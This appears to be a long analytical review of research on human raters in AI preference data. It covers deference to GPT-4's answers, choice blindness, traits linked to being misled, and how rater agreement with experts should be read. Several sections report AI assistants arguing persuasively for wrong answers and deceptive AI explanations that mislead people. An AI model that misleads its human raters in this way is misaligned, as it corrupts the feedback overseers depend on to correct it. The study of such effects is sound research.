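The second study gave people far better conditions for checking answers. Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers, who worked through 48 questions over several weeks and were asked to spend about 20 minutes researching each one online. They first read GPT-4's written answer to the question. The research made them more confident in that answer even when it was wrong, including in the group that earned a $15 bonus for every correct answer. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence for what one already believes. They suggest that participants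 grew surer of GPT-4's conclusion whenever a search confirmed any one of the claims in its answer. Half of the freelancers also had a list of research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer, but the list did not improve their accuracy.

Deferring to the model was reasonable. In the first study, participants were right 55% of the time before the conversation and 71% after it, and would have reached 75% by accepting every answer. But a company needs raters to notice the quarter of cases where the model is wrong, and a rater who always defers will miss all of them.

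Accuracy varied unusually little among the freelancers who saw only GPT-4's answer, averaging 74% with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points. If the 48 questions were independent and everyone had the same ability, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 6 points. The smaller spread means that people tended to miss the same questions, as they would if most of them accepted GPT-4's answers. Another ten people did the research without seeing any AI answer. They averaged 73%, but with a standard deviation of 12 points. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 freelancers in the main study, and another two scored 50% and 58%.

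The sample was only ten people, and the researchers did not assign them at random. If the pattern is real, though, showing raters a plausible answer first replaces their differences in ability with a bias that nearly all of them share. Choosing the best raters would then help less than withholding the answer until raters had done their own research.

### Raters who defend a choice they did not make

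In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) adapted a classic psychology experiment to preference data. In the original, Johansson and colleagues (2005) asked people to choose the more attractive of two faces, secretly handed them the other photograph, and asked them to explain their choice. People noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, and many gave detailed reasons for preferring a face they had rejected. Psychologists call this choice blindness.

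Wu recruited 50 people on Prolific, who each judged 20 pairs of short answers from a public dataset by Anthropic. The experiment ran as follows:

1. The participant read a conversation with two possible answers side by side and selected the better one.
2. After a pause of 0.8 seconds, ten of the 20 trials continued to a second page. It showed one answer under the heading "You selected this response as the better one."
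3. On six of those pages, this was true. On the other four, the page showed the answer that the participant had rejected. Neither version carried a label such as A or B, and the participant could not see the other answer.
4. The participant typed a reason for the choice.
5. Two AI models read each reason and counted the swap as detected only if the participant explicitly wrote that this was not the answer they had chosen. Criticising the answer was not enough.
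6. After the last trial, a questionnaire gave participants another chance to mention anything odd, and the researcher then explained the deception.

Participants detected 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91% went unnoticed by this measure. One participant picked an answer that linked Lucifer's title "morning star" to the planet Venus. The second page instead showed the rejected answer, which said that Lucifer is a planet, and the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

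That example is less typical than the headline figure suggests. Only 42 of the 200 reasons drew on the content of the swapped answer. Another 69 fitted the answer the participant had originally chosen, so these participants may have typed the reason they already had in mind without reading the page closely. A further 71 were too vague to trace to either answer. AI models made this classification too, though with a manual check.

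Wu reports that 40% of participants showed some awareness of the swaps. Eleven people detected at least one during the task, and nine more objected to none at the time but described the manipulation afterwards. These nine either noticed and kept quiet or became suspicious only when asked.

Participants probably differed in how readily they detected swaps, although Wu calls the effect uniform because 39 of the 50 detected none of their four. The other 11 must have made all 18 detections. If everyone had the same 9% chance of detecting each swap, 18 detections would normally be spread over about 16 people, and they would fall among 11 or fewer less than about 1% of the time. Subtracting the sampling variance, as with trap items, gives a standard deviation in true detection rates of roughly 11 to 17 percentage points, depending on how the 18 detections were divided among the 11 people. Probably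 most participants had rates near zero and a few had rates well above the average, but four swaps each are far too few to identify reliably which participants had the higher rates.

These are differences in noticing a swap, which depends on memory, attention and how far someone trusts a website to record a click. They don't show how susceptible participants are to being misled, because the participant had already chosen, perhaps correctly, when the swap happened. In the leap-year example, a rater could pick the correct answer for the right reason and give the company a good label, then overlook a swap on the next page. Another rater could be misled by the confident wrong answer and choose it, then object at once when the page showed the other one.

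The swap also has no equivalent in normal work, where the software records the rater's actual choice. The experiment is better evidence about raters' explanations and how firmly they held their preferences. A company that asks raters to justify their choices may get fluent reasons that had nothing to do with the choice. The preferences were probably often weak, since participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Wu did not ask anyone to judge the same pair twice, which would have shown directly how stable the choices were.

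### The spread behind an average

Apart from Wu's count and Recchia and colleagues' standard deviations, these results are averages. Koo and colleagues' bandwagon result could therefore have come from either of two different groups of workers, much like the uniform and mixed pools described earlier. In the first, every worker follows the claimed majority 69% of the time, and so follows it twice in a row on 47% of pairs. In the second, 47% of workers always follow the majority and the rest never do. Screening would help only with the second group.

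Koo and colleagues had the data to tell these groups apart, because they calculated a rate for each worker from 15 pairs before averaging. Those rates would have a standard deviation of about 13 percentage points in the first group, from luck alone, and 50 in the second. Smaller differences would be harder to interpret because each set of three workers judged answers to a different question, and a worker who followed the majority unusually often may just have had a harder question. Hosking and colleagues released their data, so if the records identify individual raters, someone could still estimate how much the effect of tone varies between them.

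Recchia and colleagues come closest to reporting how much raters differ in being misled. In the statistical model for their second study, the standard deviation between participants was 0.29 on the log-odds scale, against 0.85 between questions. If someone gives the correct answer a 70% probability, an increase of one standard deviation between participants raises that to 76%, and one between questions raises it to 85%. But the participant figure measures how much people varied in the probability they gave to correct answers in general, so it doesn't separate discernment from deference to GPT-4. Someone who deferred completely would do well on the three quarters of questions where GPT-4 was right.

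A direct estimate would use only the 12 questions per person on which GPT-4 was wrong. If participants got about 60% of these wrong, chance alone would give their individual error rates a standard deviation of 14 percentage points. If their true error rates also varied, with a standard deviation of 15 points, the observed standard deviation would rise to about 21 points, and 106 people are enough to detect that difference. The first study could not provide such an estimate because each participant saw only one question that the model got wrong.

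## Which people are misled more, and how stable the differences are

Most experiments show each person only a few wrong answers, so researchers have learned less about how much individuals differ than about which groups are misled more often. The comparisons below come from tasks with known answers or planted errors, so differences in taste are unlikely to explain much of the gaps between groups.

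### How large the differences are

Among the freelancers who researched GPT-4's answers, the spread between people was about a third of the spread between questions. Differences between people can be larger when researchers choose them for their beliefs. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, selected 68 people from 650 candidates. Half of them held mainstream views on COVID-19 and half were sceptical of the scientific consensus. Each judge read a claim about the disease, said whether it was true, discussed it with GPT-4o and answered again. In one version, a single AI adviser argued for a randomly assigned answer, so it was wrong about half the time.

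| Situation | Mainstream judges | Sceptical judges |
|---|---|---|
| Judge right at first, adviser wrong: judge switches to the wrong answer | 60.5% of 76 sessions | 39.1% of 64 sessions |
| Judge wrong at first, adviser right: judge switches to the right answer | 77.5% of 40 sessions | 72.1% of 43 sessions |
| Judge wrong at first, adviser agrees: judge switches to the right answer anyway | 9.3% of 43 sessions | 27.7% of 47 sessions |

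The gap in the first row is 21 percentage points. Its 95% interval would run from about 5 to 38 points if all the sessions were independent, but each judge took part in several, so the real uncertainty is greater. In a pool split equally between these two groups, this gap gives a standard deviation of about 11 points between people, before counting differences within the groups. Most rater pools are presumably less divided than one recruited from opposite camps.

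The calculation used for hits and false alarms can also roughly separate discernment from susceptibility in the first two rows. Discernment is 0.41 for the mainstream judges and 0.70 for the sceptical ones. The adviser's pull, which corresponds to susceptibility, is 0.83 and 0.25 respectively. On these figures, the mainstream judges deferred more and were worse at telling good advice from bad. However, the calculation treats the two rows as comparable, and judges who started out wrong may have faced harder claims.

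With a single adviser, the mainstream judges began slightly more accurate than the sceptical ones (63% against 59%) and ended less accurate (56% against 64%). Perhaps people who accept scientific authority also trust an adviser that cites scientific papers, as this one did. But the effect of belief is uncertain. When Rahman and colleagues modelled all the single-adviser sessions, including those in which the adviser was right and deferring to it helped, the odds of a right final answer were 0.70 times as high for mainstream judges, with an interval from 0.42 to 1.10 (p = 0.11).

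In other samples, people differ so little that luck could account for the whole spread in scores. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, gave students 30 hard questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, each with two possible answers. Before any AI was involved, the 123 students in the first experiment averaged 49%, with individual scores from 30% to 67%. If everyone had guessed, the lowest and highest scores would typically have been around 26% and 74%. Students who rated themselves as more expert did answer more accurately, so some of the differences were real, even though they can't be seen in the range of scores. These scores measure discernment without a misleading cue, and the differences that matter most for preference data appear only when there is one.

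### Need for cognition

Jones and colleagues created such a pull by having each participant discuss five of the questions with an AI assistant instructed to argue for an assigned answer as persuasively as it could. In the first four conversations, the assistant was always right, right half the time or always wrong. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant, and they recorded how often participants switched to its answer. Only some participants saw the correct answer after each conversation. The first three experiments used GPT-4.5 and students from one American university, and the fourth used GPT-5 and adults recruited online.

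The table shows how often participants switched in the fifth conversation, depending on the assistant's record in the first four.

| Experiment | Correct answers shown | Participant's answer to the fifth question | Always right before | Half right before | Always wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Held with low confidence | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | No | Held with low confidence | 90% | 88% | 89% |
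| 3 | Yes | Right, held with high confidence | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3 | No | Right, held with high confidence | 38% | – | 48% |
| 4 | Yes | Held with high confidence | 90% | 55% | – |

The 48% is the closest of these figures to a result from a trap item. These participants had the right answer, and confidence on the fifth question averaged 95%. Nearly half of them still changed their minds when the assistant gave its fifth wrong answer in a row. Random switching would have produced about 3%. The 89% in the second experiment isn't a rate of being misled, because participants had little confidence in their own answers and the assistant's final answer was right for about half of them.

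Each person had only one fifth conversation, so the 48% could come from students who were all about equally susceptible or from a mix of more and less susceptible students. A questionnaire on susceptibility to persuasion helps somewhat to distinguish these possibilities. One of its ten parts measures need for cognition, the tendency to engage in effortful thinking. Across the first three experiments, each additional standard deviation of need for cognition was associated with 3.9 percentage points less switching.

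Based on the link between need for cognition and switching, the estimated minimum for the standard deviation in switching between people is 3.9 points (95% interval about 1 to 7). The full spread is probably larger, because one part of a questionnaire can't capture everything that makes a person persuadable. But the trait has a small effect compared with the situation. Showing participants the correct answers reduced the success of the always-wrong assistant from 48% to 21%, about the change expected from a difference of seven standard deviations in need for cognition.

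The link is fairly weak evidence. Jones and colleagues had not planned the analysis in advance, and within single experiments the questionnaire predicted persuasion only weakly and inconsistently. After they corrected for testing ten traits, the link between need for cognition and switching narrowly missed significance (p = 0.054), although the link with changes in confidence remained significant (p = 0.009). Participants also filled in the questionnaire after the conversations, so a student who had just changed their mind several times might have described themselves as less fond of hard thinking.

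The analysis measured resistance to the assistant whether or not the assistant was right. A student who ignored all advice would count as highly resistant but would miss every correction. In the terms used earlier, need for cognition might go with a lower b (less pull from the argument) but not with a higher a (better recognition of the right answer).

People's confidence in a particular answer made a bigger difference than their need for cognition. According to a model that pools the four experiments, an AI would talk 82% of people out of a right answer they held with 50% confidence, but only 60% out of one they held with 90% confidence. Confidence made much less difference when the answer was wrong (83% and 77%). This suggests that people with real knowledge can use it to resist a false argument. But confidence is a poor sign of such knowledge, because 45% of the answers that participants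 gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. Since confidence varies from question to question, the same person may resist one false argument and accept the next.

### Attitudes to AI

Raters may also differ in how readily they assume that an AI is right. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 online workers to check figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Each worker saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions, each with a suggested value, and marked each suggestion as correct or incorrect. The researchers had prepared the suggestions themselves and made some of them wrong. They scored only the last seven tables, four of which had a wrong suggestion.

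A week earlier, 1,230 of these workers had answered six questions about their attitudes to AI and automation. Those with less favourable attitudes accepted fewer wrong suggestions and were more accurate overall, but they also rejected more correct suggestions. Attitudes remained linked to accuracy and missed errors after the researchers adjusted for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent on the task. Beck and colleagues call attitudes the strongest predictor of performance. Workers who had not taken the survey performed much like those favourable to AI, so a company that recruits online without asking about attitudes may get a workforce that leans towards accepting AI suggestions.

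The sceptics' advantage depends partly on how often the AI is wrong. Suppose a worker becomes ten percentage points more likely to reject every suggestion, right or wrong. The AI's suggestions were wrong on four of the seven scored tables and right on three, so this worker's accuracy would rise by 1.4 points. If only one suggestion in ten were wrong, the same change would reduce accuracy by 8 points. The sceptics' higher accuracy in this experiment therefore does not necessarily mean that they are better at telling right suggestions from wrong ones. Some of it could come from rejecting more suggestions overall.

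Accuracy also depended heavily on the kind of error. Workers caught 82% of the spelling mistakes, such as confused digits, and about 77% of the values taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of the errors that required understanding the task's rules. Only 21% correctly judged a suggestion that was right but looked wrong to anyone who didn't know that companies can count the emissions from their electricity in two ways. Each person had just seven scored tables, so luck alone could give individual accuracies a standard deviation of up to 18 percentage points. The experiment is therefore much better at comparing groups of hundreds than at identifying careless individuals.

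In *Deceptive AI Systems That Give Explanations Are More Convincing Than Honest AI*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) found a similar link with trust. Their 1,192 participants rated news headlines or trivia statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), saw an AI's verdict and could then revise their rating. Half of the verdicts were wrong. Some participants also read an explanation of the verdict by GPT-3. A wrong verdict alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. A wrong explanation increased these shifts by another 0.32 and 0.72 points.

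Wrong verdicts misled people more if they trusted the AI more. For each additional standard deviation of trust, a wrong verdict raised belief in false headlines by another 0.38 points and lowered belief in true ones by another 0.64. Adding an explanation did not significantly change the influence of trust. But Danry and colleagues measured trust after the task, so people may have called the AI trustworthy because they had just accepted its verdicts. Beck's survey is better evidence in this respect because the workers took it a week before they saw any suggestions.

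### Reflection, knowledge and open-mindedness

In an experiment by Danry and colleagues, people who scored higher on a cognitive reflection test were not significantly better protected against the AI's wrong verdicts, with or without explanations. The experiment used three items from the test, which measures whether people stop to think again by asking questions with a tempting first answer. In earlier research, though, people with higher scores were better at recognising false news.

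The result doesn't rule out a useful amount of protection. For true headlines, both estimates were in that direction, at 0.16 and 0.25 points per standard deviation, and the p-values imply 95% intervals with upper ends of about 0.4 and 0.6. A three-item test also measures reflection imprecisely, which makes any real link look weaker. Participants paid some attention to the reasoning, since wrong explanations raised belief in false headlines less when the conclusion did not follow from them. Danry and colleagues suggest that people may defer to an AI that looks like a fact-checker even if they would have thought harder on their own.

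Self-rated knowledge did not help either. People who said they knew more about a headline's topic believed false headlines more after reading a deceptive explanation, by 0.18 points per standard deviation (p = 0.02). Danry and colleagues suggest that overconfidence may be the reason. The finding is fragile because it is one of many such tests and the corresponding effect for true headlines was not significant.

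Jones's experiments with students give firmer evidence that feeling knowledgeable is not enough to protect people from being misled. Students who rated themselves as more expert in physics, logic or probability answered more accurately before the conversations, so their ratings had some basis. But they were no harder to persuade in any of the three subjects, and in probability they were slightly easier to persuade (p = 0.036). Only 3% of the ratings were "advanced", so the comparison is mostly between people who knew a little and people who knew nothing. The assistant could also invent facts and calculations that a first-year course would not teach students to check. For both reasons, the result may not contradict the idea that ignorance leaves people dependent on tone and length.

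Before the task began, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) measured participants' need for cognition and actively open-minded thinking, which is roughly the willingness to consider evidence against one's own view. The 214 participants then reviewed AI output for five writing tasks. The output for each task was a plan and a draft based on it. Three of the plans contained a planted fault: a wrong step, a missing step or several irrelevant steps. Participants judged how ready the output was to use before and after an exercise meant to make them think. Depending on the group, the exercise consisted of questions about what the plan assumed, what would happen if a key step changed, or both. A control group only clicked a button to proceed.

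Thinking styles and familiarity with generative AI influenced how likely people were to revise their first judgement. How much they relied on faulty output depended mainly on which exercise they did, and the one about assumptions reduced this reliance most. Confusing these two outcomes could make a trait look protective when it isn't, because changing "ready" to "not ready" improves a judgement only if the plan is faulty, and two of the plans were sound. An open-minded rater who takes every objection seriously could revise more often and be right less often. People also misjudged what helped them, finding the exercise about changing a key step more helpful than the one about assumptions.

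These studies provide stronger evidence linking missed errors to a favourable attitude to AI than to thinking style or knowledge. In both Beck's and Rahman's experiments, more sceptical people were harder to mislead, but the scepticism was about AI in one and COVID-19 in the other. Neither team tested whether the same people were sceptical about both.

### Whether the differences last over time

None of these experiments measured stability directly by comparing the same people's errors on two separate occasions. Such a comparison would need a correction for luck, because chance variation in scores on short tests can make stable differences look unstable. In the earlier example with 20 trap items, only 53% of the variance in scores came from real differences between raters. If the same raters took a similar test a month later, the two sets of scores would correlate at only 0.53 even if nobody's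 susceptibility had changed. An observed correlation of 0.30 would then imply a true one of 0.30 / 0.53, or 0.57. With 80 items per test, 82% of the variance would come from real differences, so perfectly stable differences would produce a correlation of 0.82.

Beck's survey gives some indirect evidence that the differences persist. Attitudes that workers reported one week predicted how many wrong suggestions they accepted the next, so whatever the survey measured lasted at least that long.

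Over shorter periods, feedback can change how easily an assistant persuades people. In Jones's first experiment, where participants saw the correct answer each time, the always-wrong assistant persuaded 56% of those who disagreed with it in the first conversation and 35% in the fourth. The always-right assistant's rate rose from 80% to 95%. In the second experiment, without feedback, persuasion showed no systematic change from one conversation to the next. Similarly, Beck and colleagues found that whether the first three suggestions were all right or all wrong made no clear difference to how workers treated the other seven.

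Participants without feedback were less likely to be persuaded when the assistant was wrong. In the early conversations of the third experiment, which concerned questions they felt sure about, the assistant persuaded 81% of those who disagreed with it when it was right and 48% when it was wrong. But resisting some false claims did not make them warier of the assistant later. Jones and colleagues think people may have been confident enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the assistant was unreliable.

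Older research on advice suggested that people can learn which advisers are poor without being told. In one study, participants guessed the years of historical events, and an adviser could reveal ignorance by suggesting an absurd year or a very wide range. Jones and colleagues argue that a choice between two options reveals less, and that a fluent argument can make up for an implausible answer. Raters who produce preference data also choose between two options and read fluent arguments. A rater who never finds out which choices were wrong has little reason to change, so lack of feedback alone could make differences between raters persist through months of work.

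Distress might also make a rater more or less susceptible, even if the rater learns nothing. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* suggests that distress makes judgements drift, though this is only a hypothesis. If it is right, a test taken while a rater is calm would poorly predict that rater's labels after hours of reading disturbing material.

### Whether they carry over to other tasks

Some differences seem to depend on the set-up. Rahman and colleagues also had judges hear debates between two AI systems. Final accuracy in the debates was 71% for mainstream judges and 69% for sceptical ones, so the gap seen with a single adviser had almost disappeared. Mainstream judges gave up a right answer for a wrong one in 9% of debate sessions, compared with 23% of sessions with a single adviser. However, the effect of belief did not differ significantly between the two formats (p = 0.13),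 so the gap may not really have closed. If it did, mainstream judges were more easily misled only when nobody argued the other side.

Results for age also vary by task. Workers aged 35 and over accepted fewer of the wrong suggestions in Beck's study than younger workers did, but in the study of AI-generated portraits, the ability to tell real faces from fake ones declined with age. These results don't conflict, because checking a table takes patience, while judging a face depends on something closer to eyesight. A company that chose raters by age based on one result could therefore do worse on the other task.

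Outside AI research, psychologists have better tools for measuring how easily different people are misled. The Misinformation Susceptibility Test asks people to sort 20 headlines into real and fake. Half of the headlines are real, so people can't score well just by calling everything fake.

Headlines are quite different from the answers that raters compare. A headline makes a single claim, often about politics, and people may accept it because it suits their side. A rater usually compares two long answers to the same question, with arguments and formatting that can hide a mistake. People who scored higher on cognitive reflection had no clear advantage once an AI supplied its own verdict, so we shouldn't assume that skill at judging headlines carries over to rating answers.

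The best-known evidence that good judgement lasts for years comes from forecasting. The Good Judgment Project, which competed in a tournament funded by the US intelligence community, followed thousands of volunteers as they estimated the chances of political and economic events. Its top forecasters, the superforecasters Irving and Askell had in mind, mostly continued to do well in later years. If their early success had been pure luck, their results would have fallen back to the average. But the organisers had also put them in teams together, so part of their later success may be due to working with other top forecasters.

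In both forecasting and rating, people weigh incomplete evidence and often have to resist a confident story. But forecasters can research a question for days and revise their estimates as news arrives, while a rater typically reads two answers and moves on. Forecasters also eventually learn what happened and receive a score. Jones's participants adjusted to an unreliable assistant only when they had that kind of feedback, which raters seldom get.

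## How rater errors compare with expert judgement

Most comparisons have no known correct answer, so researchers often check raters against experts and report how often the two agree. These agreement rates are easy to misread because they depend on the experts' mistakes as well as the raters'.

### What an agreement figure means

Suppose a rater and an expert judge the same pairs of answers and agree on 63% of them. If the expert is always right, the rater is right 63% of the time. But if the two are equally accurate and make their mistakes independently, each is right about 75% of the time.

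To see why, let p be the rater's accuracy and e the expert's. With only two options, they agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

agreement = p × e + (1 − p) × (1 − e),

which can be rewritten as

2 × agreement − 1 = (2p − 1) × (2e − 1).

For 63% agreement, the left side of the formula is 0.26. If the expert is always right (e = 1), the rater is right 63% of the time (p = 0.63). If they are equally accurate (p = e), 2p − 1 is the square root of 0.26, or 0.51, so each is right about 75.5% of the time. The formula treats rater and expert alike, so 63% agreement could also mean that the rater is always right and the expert is wrong 37% of the time. *Methodological reflections for AI alignment research using human feedback* (2023) suggests also measuring how often researchers agree with each other, in case the researcher who checked the raters judges differently from the others.

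The rate at which experts agree with each other can be used to estimate how accurate both experts and raters are. If two equally good experts agree 73% of the time, each is right about 84% of the time, and a rater who agrees with them 63% of the time is right about 69% of the time. By the same arithmetic, a rater who agrees with an expert as often as another expert does is just as accurate as the experts. Expecting raters to reach 90% agreement makes little sense if the experts themselves reach 73%.

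All of this assumes that mistakes are independent, which isn't true when there is a shared bias. In the earlier example, raters were right 70% of the time overall but mostly wrong on pairs with a strong cue. Two such raters would agree 66% of the time, and the formula would give an accuracy of 78% instead of 70%. Agreement with an expert also overstates a rater's accuracy if the same cues mislead both.

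People also disagree with themselves. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days and chose the same side 68% of the time. The rate was 74% when they had first called one answer much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better. If each person has a stable preference and departs from it at random, a 68% repeat rate means that about 80% of labels match that preference, so even a perfect model of these people's preferences would fail to match about a fifth of their labels. The sample is small, and the 68% has a margin of error of about 11 points.

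Many papers report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

kappa = (agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

When raters choose between two options that each win half the time, 63% agreement gives a kappa of 0.26 after correcting for chance. The correction matters most when nearly all labels are the same. In *PairPref* (2026), annotators agreed on 97.75% of their judgements on one question, but they would have agreed on 97.77% by chance, so kappa was slightly below zero. Their high agreement doesn't show whether they would recognise an exception to the common label.

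Selecting labels can also inflate agreement. For each comparison, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a dataset that includes code and several languages, kept the three labels that agreed most. With five labels on a two-way choice, at least three are always identical, so this rule would produce perfect agreement even if all five people guessed.

### Raters and the researchers who hired them

The best-known agreement figures come from early projects at OpenAI and Anthropic, whose researchers did some of the rating themselves. For *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI paid people by the hour to compare summaries of Reddit posts. On the subset that researchers had labelled most, the labellers agreed with researchers 77% of the time (±2 points), while researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time (±4 points). Taken literally, these rates make the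 labellers about 90% accurate and the researchers 84%. Given the margins of error, the two groups could have been equally good, but nothing suggests that the labellers were worse.

Researchers agreed with each other on about 65% of the hardest comparisons and 80% of the easiest. When they discussed a comparison, they agreed about 95% of the time. Many of their disagreements were therefore not fixed differences in taste, although people can also reach agreement because one of them is more insistent.

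Stiennon and colleagues also report that taking the majority of three labels raised labellers' agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%. If labellers and researchers were all 83% accurate and made independent mistakes, agreement would have risen to 78%, so the labellers probably had few biases that the researchers lacked. This comparison would not reveal a bias common to both groups.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022), the InstructGPT paper, reports that labellers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. A second group, which had produced none of the training data, agreed 77.3% of the time. These figures are similar to the ones for summaries, but they compare labellers only with other labellers, so we can't tell from them whether an expert would have chosen differently.

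Agreement was much lower at Anthropic, where Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) compared crowd workers with the company's researchers on about 320 pairs in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Average agreement was about 63%, which they call poor, with a margin of error of about five points. They suspect that the sample was harder than the rest of the data. They let workers decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, and selected workers mainly for writing interesting conversations. They told workers that lying isn't helpful but didn't expect them to check many facts, and workers often preferred answers with web addresses that didn't work.

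The participants in Wu's choice-blindness experiment judged pairs from this same dataset and matched the existing labels only 56.1% of the time. Those labels came from crowd workers, so this figure also measures agreement between raters. If Wu's participants and the original workers were equally accurate, each group was right about 67% of the time. The 63% agreement with researchers then implies that the researchers were right about 87% of the time. This estimate is rough because the two agreement figures come from different samples of pairs, but it suggests that researchers were about 20 points more accurate than raters, whereas there was no gap in the summarisation project.

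Training may explain much of the difference. OpenAI gave its labellers detailed instructions, a chat room for questions and calls with the researchers about disagreements, and it dismissed those who performed worst. This probably made the labellers more careful. It also taught them the researchers' standard, which would raise agreement even if that standard were wrong.

### Answers with planted errors

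An experimenter who plants errors in answers knows which answer is better without asking an expert. Wu and Aji did this in *Style Over Substance* (2023), using 40 questions that need no special knowledge. GPT-4 wrote six kinds of answer to each question: one correct, one with a minor factual error, one with about three minor factual errors, one with about three major factual errors, one with spelling mistakes and one with poor grammar. Each kind came in a long version of about 100 words and a short one of about 50. The researchers checked all the answers by hand and corrected any that did not fit the description.

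Some errors were easier to spot than others. For a question about coping with stress, the answer with minor errors recommended meditation guided by an invented professional called John Zen. The answer with major errors recommended ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga", a blend of flute-playing and yoga.

On Amazon Mechanical Turk, 377 crowd workers judged every pairing of the 12 versions in both orders. They made 5,280 comparisons in all, an average of 14 each. Twenty experts judged 200 of the same comparisons, ten each. Both groups could declare a tie.

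Wu and Aji turned the choices into Elo ratings, the system used in chess. A lead of 100 points means an expected score of 64%, and a lead of 200 points means 76%, with a tie counting as half a win. The table shows how many points an answer lost for each fault, averaged over the long and short versions. The last row shows the average loss for being short.

| Fault | Crowd workers | Experts |
|---|---|---|
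| One minor factual error | −8 | 45 |
| About three minor factual errors | 39 | 147 |
| About three major factual errors | 50 | 234 |
| Spelling mistakes | 40 | 34 |
| Poor grammar | 63 | 114 |
| Half the length | 93 | 154 |

The groups differed most clearly on major factual errors. Answers with these errors lost almost five times as many points with experts as with crowd workers. The crowd workers penalised poor grammar slightly more than advice to drink ten cups of coffee. Ignorance probably doesn't explain this, because the errors are so obvious. The workers may not have read closely, although the website made them wait 20 seconds before answering.

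Crowd workers rated long answers with major errors higher than short correct ones (1,025 points against 970), while experts rated them lower (892 against 1,029). Based on these ratings, crowd workers would be expected to prefer the wrong answer about 58% of the time, and experts about 31%. This pairing is close to a trap item, with length as the misleading cue.

Asking crowd workers directly about accuracy didn't help them spot errors. In a second round, Wu and Aji had people judge accuracy, helpfulness and language separately. On accuracy, crowd workers scored short answers with several major errors almost the same as short correct ones (955 and 963 points).

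Experts missed errors too. A single minor error lowered an answer's rating by only 45 points, and experts rated long answers containing one (1,137) above short correct answers (1,029). Their ratings are much less certain than the crowd workers', because each version appeared in only about 33 expert comparisons. The margin of error for individual faults is roughly 100 points, so the experts' penalties for one minor error and for spelling could be zero.

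The experts also preferred longer answers, and the table doesn't show that their preference was weaker than the crowd workers'. Wu and Aji describe experts as the judges least biased towards length, based on how often each group chose the longer answer. In terms of the earlier statistical model, though, the ratings suggest that the experts had more discernment about facts but not necessarily less susceptibility to length. Being short lowered an answer's rating less than major errors did among experts, but nearly twice as much as major errors did among crowd workers. Some of the experts' preference may also reflect the extra information in longer answers.

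On the 200 comparisons that both groups judged, the kappa between experts and crowd workers was only 0.08, so an expert's choice on a given pair barely predicted a crowd worker's. This doesn't mean that one group was nearly always wrong, because many pairs differed only slightly in quality and both groups used ties.

### Labels checked a second time

Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, looked for labelling errors in four datasets in which people had marked whether a text was factually consistent with its source, a judgement that depends little on taste. Several language models labelled 160 examples from each dataset. Where the models disagreed with the original label, two of the researchers judged the example independently without seeing either label, then discussed any differences.

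By this standard, 6% of the original labels were wrong in a paraphrase dataset, 8% in a fact-checking dataset, 17% in a summary dataset and 21% in a dialogue dataset. For example, one source described Hillary Clinton as the Democratic nominee in 2016, but someone had marked "She is the nominee in 2016" as inconsistent with it.

The true error rates may be higher, because Nahum and colleagues accepted the original label whenever the models agreed with it, and so could not find errors that the models shared with the human labelers. The models weren't a reliable reference on their own, since the researchers sided with them in only 28% to 62% of the disputed cases, depending on the dataset.

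Preference labels are harder to check because an answer can be better in several ways. In *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024) audited Anthropic's dataset with eight reward models that had scored well on a public test. All eight disagreed with the human label on 7% of pairs, and between five and seven disagreed on another 19%. But the models were trained on other preference data and may share biases, so the 26% total measures disagreement and can't be treated as an error rate.

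To find out what lay behind the disagreement, Yeh and colleagues had three annotators review 160 pairs and explain their choices. The annotators could also mark both answers as good or both as bad, options that the original workers lacked. The review identified six causes of unreliable labels:

- The original worker made a clear mistake.
- The question was a matter of personal taste.
- People cared about different qualities.
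- People cared about the same quality but set the bar at different heights.
- Both answers gave harmful advice.
- Both answers were false or irrelevant.

Clear mistakes were concentrated in the 7% of pairs on which all eight models contradicted the label. Where the annotators also reversed the label, they attributed 64% of cases to a mistake by the worker. In one case, a user asked what to buy a dog for Christmas, and the worker preferred the suggestion to ask the dog over a list that included a bed and toys. Such mistakes in this group would make up at most about 4.5% of the dataset, although the other groups also contain some.

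When both answers were bad, the original worker still had to pick one. An expert given the same two options would have to do the same, so agreement between them on such pairs would be weak evidence about either person's judgement. Adding a "both are bad" option, as Yeh and colleagues recommend, would remove many of these forced labels without replacing any raters.

### Style and taste

MultiPref, a preference dataset from 2024, includes both ordinary raters and experts, who qualified by education, such as a bachelor's or graduate degree. Four people judged each of its roughly 10,000 pairs. *Diverging Preferences* gives one agreement figure for all 189 annotators together, a kappa of 0.268, so it doesn't show whether the experts chose differently from the other raters.

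An analysis of disagreements in MultiPref and HelpSteer2 suggests how much expertise could change. Raters disagreed about which answer was better on 39% of MultiPref's pairs, not counting those with only ties and slight preferences. Among the disagreements the researchers examined, length played a part in 38%, formatting in 20%, and faults such as factual errors in 14%. In HelpSteer2, raters disagreed on 24% of pairs, and faults played a part in 24% of those disagreements. Disagreements involving a fault would therefore make up 5 to 6% of all pairs in each dataset. Faults that every rater misses cause no disagreement, so there could be more errors than this figure shows.

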